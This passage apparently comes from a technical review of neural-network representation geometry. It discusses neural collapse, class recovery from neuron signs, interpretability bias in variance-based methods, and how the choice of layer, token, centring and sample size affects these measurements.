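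One could object that these aren't biases, because the features require different computations and changing the answer for a strongly represented feature takes a larger intervention. Lampinen and colleagues accept much of this, but reply that the investigator's conclusions are biased whatever we call the representations. Causal tests only partly solve the problem, because researchers usually use the same variance-based methods to choose which directions to test.

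Lampinen and colleagues also describe an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The computation is systematic even though none of its intermediate states is readable in any simple way. Nobody suggests that trained networks work like this, but the example shows that a systematic computation need not produce representations with a simple geometry.

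### Classes without collapse

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Sign Code*, showed that classes can be easy to recover from representations that are far from collapsed. They split each neuron's output into its sign and its size. For example, the representations (0.1, −3) and (5, −0.2) are 5.6 units apart but have the same signs. They then classified each test image by the labels of the training images whose last-layer signs most closely matched its own.

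In sufficiently wide and deep networks, this method came within 3 percentage points of the full model's accuracy. But in networks trained on photographs of house numbers, NC1 was mostly above 1, meaning the spread within classes exceeded the spread between them. Choosing the nearest class mean was at best 60% to 70% accurate, compared with about 80% for the full model. Looking only for collapse would have missed class structure that was clearly visible in the signs.

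The computation also depended on the signs, since flipping 20% of them reduced accuracy to about chance. In ResNets, replacing every size with a random number left accuracy at 93% to 95%, but the researchers held the original signs fixed at every layer, so the two interventions aren't quite symmetrical.

They also found that networks did better on new images when training images with similar signs had the same label. A penalty that pushed the signs of same-class images apart left training accuracy at 97% but cut test accuracy to about 40%. This is more promising for premise 2 than collapse is, although the penalty may have changed other things about the network. Training on random labels would be a harder test, since a network that memorised them might also give images with the same label similar signs.

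These results show that a model can have classes without neural collapse. They all come from small image classifiers whose classes were objects rather than grades of quality, so they don't show that a language model without collapse has classes for quality.

### Layer, token, centring and sample

Some disagreements about geometry come from where and how researchers measure it. Zhang and colleagues count loops that connect different classes in the arrangement of held-out images, a number that rises as a network memorises wrong labels. At the final layer, the count rose by 142 to 156 in a vision transformer, an image classifier with a design similar to a language model's, which is close to the rise of 173 in a ResNet. The effect had first seemed weak in the transformer, mostly because they had taken its representations from an intermediate layer, the fourth block, and those of the other networks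 from the final layer.

Even in the same model, what the model seems mainly to represent can depend on which layer is examined. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to answer questions about strings of nested brackets. Nesting depth explained the most variance in the last layer of the part that processes the string, but the type of the first bracket explained the most just before the output.

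The choice of token matters because in most language models, the representation at a token can reflect only the text up to that point. If a 1,000-token essay contains a fatal error at token 900, only the last tenth of the representations can reflect it. Averaging over the whole essay would dilute the signal, while the last token might show it clearly. For instance, the narrowing in Puri and Prakash's reward models was much stronger at the last token than in the average over all tokens.

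Centring the means of two balanced classes always makes them point in opposite directions, however small the angle between them was before. It also matters which mean we subtract. Suppose the good essays have a mean of 1 along some direction, the bad ones have a mean of −1, and 90% of the sample is good. The average of the two class means is 0, which is equally far from both. The average of all the essays is 0.8, which is 0.2 from the good mean and 1.8 from the bad one. Subtracting the average of all the essays would therefore make the class means look very unequal only because bad essays were scarce.

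Sample size also limits what these measurements can show. The centred representations of 20 essays span at most 19 dimensions, however many the model uses. Zhang and colleagues counted loops within classes in three networks. They found 21, 28 and about 31 loops using a subsample of 2,000 images, but 16, 26 and 25 using the full test set, so the second and third networks changed places. They also found about 30 loops when they ran the same procedure on random noise, no different from trained networks, so that count came from the measuring procedure rather than the networks.
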